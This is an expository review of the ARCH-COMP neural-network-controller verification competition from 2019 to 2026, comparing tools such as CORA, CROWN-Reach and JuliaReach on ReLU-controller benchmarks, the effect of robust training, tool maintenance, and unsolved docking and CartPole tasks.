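The competition for neural-network controllers began in 2019 with five benchmarks. According to Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, the three participating tools verified fewer than two of them on average. That count includes two instances in which a tanh controller replaced a ReLU controller to suit one of the tools. The *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report* (Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2021) presented results for JuliaReach, NNV and Verisig. Each team used its own computer, so the running times were not comparable. Since 2023, all the tools have run on the same server, which has a 64-core processor and 995 gigabytes of memory.

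CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach, NNV and GoTube took part in 2024. In 2025, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues list the same tools, with immrax in place of GoTube. NNV dropped out before the 2026 round. POLAR's developers co-wrote the *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022), but neither POLAR-Express nor Verisig took part from 2024 to 2026, so neither set of results compares POLAR-Express directly with CROWN-Reach.

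All of these tools accept ReLU. Immrax and CROWN-Reach both use CROWN's linear bounds. NNV uses star sets, which are linear images of sets with flat faces and can represent the output of a ReLU network exactly.

GoTube gives a weaker guarantee than the other four tools. It builds a tube that contains the trajectories with a chosen level of confidence, which was 90 per cent in the competition. It passed almost every benchmark, including some that the other tools failed. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues caution that the comparison may not be fair, because the other tools' verdicts hold with certainty.

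Sasaki and colleagues specify ReLU controllers for three of the 2026 benchmarks: one TORA controller, a navigation robot and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The cruise-control, unicycle, pendulum and airplane benchmarks date from 2021 or earlier, and according to Schilling and colleagues, all the controllers in the 2021 round used ReLU. The table shows the 2026 results for continuous-time benchmarks that have ReLU controllers and whose properties hold. If a team reported dividing the initial set, the number of pieces appears after the time.

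| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control (5 × 20) | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| TORA (3 × 100) | 9.0 s | 2.9 s, 12 pieces | 65.6 s, 240 pieces |
| Unicycle (1 × 500) | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s, 21 pieces |
| Single pendulum | 4.1 s | 0.6 s | 4.1 s, 12 pieces |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown | 67 s, 225 pieces | 825 s, 72 pieces |
| Navigation, standard training (2 × 64) | 412 s, recursive splitting | 135 s, 640 pieces | not verified |
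| Navigation, robust training (2 × 64) | 2.3 s | 22 s, 25 pieces | 7.6 s |

At least one tool proved every property in the table. All three tools also showed that the airplane and the double pendulum's "more robust" controller violate their specifications.

Immrax verified cruise control in 0.12 seconds and the robust navigation controller in 33 seconds, but only for versions in which the controller reacts continuously. In that version of the single pendulum, a simulated run misses the required range, so immrax reported a violation. The other three tools proved that the pendulum meets the requirement, but for a version without continuous feedback, so both results can be correct.

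The collision-avoidance system has nine ReLU networks, each with five layers of 20 neurons. It advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot may then choose among several accelerations. The specification covers every choice, but the tools analyzed only two strategies, in which the pilot always takes the middle acceleration or always takes the one that brings the aircraft closest together. CORA and CROWN-Reach agreed on all eight cases, finding three safe and five unsafe, though each safe result holds only for the strategy assumed in that case.

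JuliaReach's results on TORA could give the impression that ReLU is the problem. Its developers write that the approximation error for the ReLU controller is hard to control, and they needed 240 pieces. For the sigmoid and mixed controllers they needed no splitting and took less than 0.2 seconds each. But the ReLU controller also has a harder task:

- its network has 300 hidden neurons instead of 60;
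- its initial box is 0.1 wide in every direction, while the other box is at most 0.03 wide;
- it has to keep the system within bounds for 20 seconds, while the others have to reach a target within 5.

### The effect of training

The navigation benchmark allows a better-controlled comparison. Its two controllers have the same layers and activations, and they steer the same robot past the same obstacle to the same goal. The first was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the second with a procedure that updated the weights using whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the second about 180 times as fast as the first, and CROWN-Reach about six times as fast. JuliaReach could verify only the second.

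Whether a tool finds a proof can therefore depend on the weights alone. This suggests that engineers who can choose how to train a controller may gain more from training it to be easier to verify than from changing tools. Sasaki and colleagues' results cover only one pair of controllers, so the size of the gain could be very different for others.

### Progress and maintenance

The competition has used the same 12 benchmarks since 2024, so each tool's results can be compared across years. CORA failed on the standard navigation controller in 2024 but had a proof by 2026. CROWN-Reach's times barely changed. JuliaReach took 184 seconds for the ReLU controller on TORA in 2024, 232 seconds in 2025 and 66 seconds in 2026. Sasaki and colleagues explain that updates to the Julia compiler had slowed the old code considerably, so the developers restructured their Taylor model libraries.

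A tool can thus get worse without any change to its own code, and a running time published several years ago may no longer be reproducible. CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax participated in 2026, which is some evidence that their teams still maintain them. NNV, POLAR-Express and Verisig did not participate, but their developers may still be maintaining them.

The developers still tune their own tools for each benchmark. In the 2024 report, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proposed a round with unseen benchmarks and no tuning, which would show how the tools perform for an ordinary user. The 2026 round reused the known benchmarks, and CORA's developers again tuned the tool's parameters for all of them.

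### What remained unsolved

For two of the benchmarks, no tool with a full guarantee has verified the complete initial set. One is a spacecraft docking task, whose controller has two layers of 256 tanh neurons. The other is CartPole, in which a cart must balance a pole. Sasaki and colleagues do not name the activation function of the CartPole controller.

They attribute the difficulty of the docking task to its nonlinear specification, which limits the spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the target. Results from two tools suggest that this is only part of the explanation. CORA's reachable set grew uncontrollably even though the simulated runs looked stable, and JuliaReach was not precise enough for the full initial set but succeeded when its developers halved the range of initial velocities.

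The initial set is also unusually wide, with each position coordinate ranging from 70 to 106. Wang and colleagues report that POLAR-Express, CORA and JuliaReach all verified a docking benchmark, but its position coordinates started between 24 and 26, its initial velocity was fixed, and its controller had only two layers of 64 neurons.

Sasaki and colleagues suspect that frequent control steps make CartPole hard to verify. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the task lasts 10 seconds, so a tool has to pass the enclosure through the network 500 times, compared with 50 times for cruise control. CORA proved the property after its developers reduced the initial set to 40 per cent of its original width in each dimension.

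### How large the verified ReLU controllers are

In Wang and colleagues' comparison, every controller with ReLU has two to four inputs and at most three layers of 100 neurons. All their benchmarks with six or 12 state variables use sigmoid or tanh. Their conclusion that POLAR-Express can verify all the benchmarks is therefore not evidence about ReLU controllers for larger systems.

The competition includes somewhat larger networks. Its largest verified ReLU network is the unicycle controller, with 500 neurons in a single layer, and its deepest have five hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues describe the competition's networks as fairly simple, with at most a thousand neurons each, and note that tools can analyse larger networks in isolation.

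Across both sets of results, the verified ReLU system with the most state variables is cruise control, which has six. Its plant is almost linear, however, because the only nonlinear term is air drag, with a coefficient of 0.0001. The lead car also moves independently of the car behind it. The airplane has 12 state variables, but its controller violates the specification, and showing this takes only one validated trajectory. Dutta and colleagues did compute flowpipes for a larger system, a 17-state quadrotor with a ReLU controller, but from an initial box at most 0.01 wide.

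Wang and colleagues believe that the main obstacles to larger systems are the number of state variables, the length of the control steps and the number of steps. Their times illustrate the effect of the number of state variables. On a single thread, POLAR-Express spent about 16 seconds per control step on the sigmoid network for the 12-state quadrotor and 0.18 seconds on the ReLU network for benchmark 5, although the quadrotor's network has fewer hidden neurons (192 compared with 300). The activation accounts for some of this difference, since on benchmark 5 the sigmoid network took about twice as long as the ReLU network of the same size. Much of the rest probably comes from computing with polynomials in 12 variables instead of three. A ReLU controller for the same quadrotor would also require polynomials in 12 variables.
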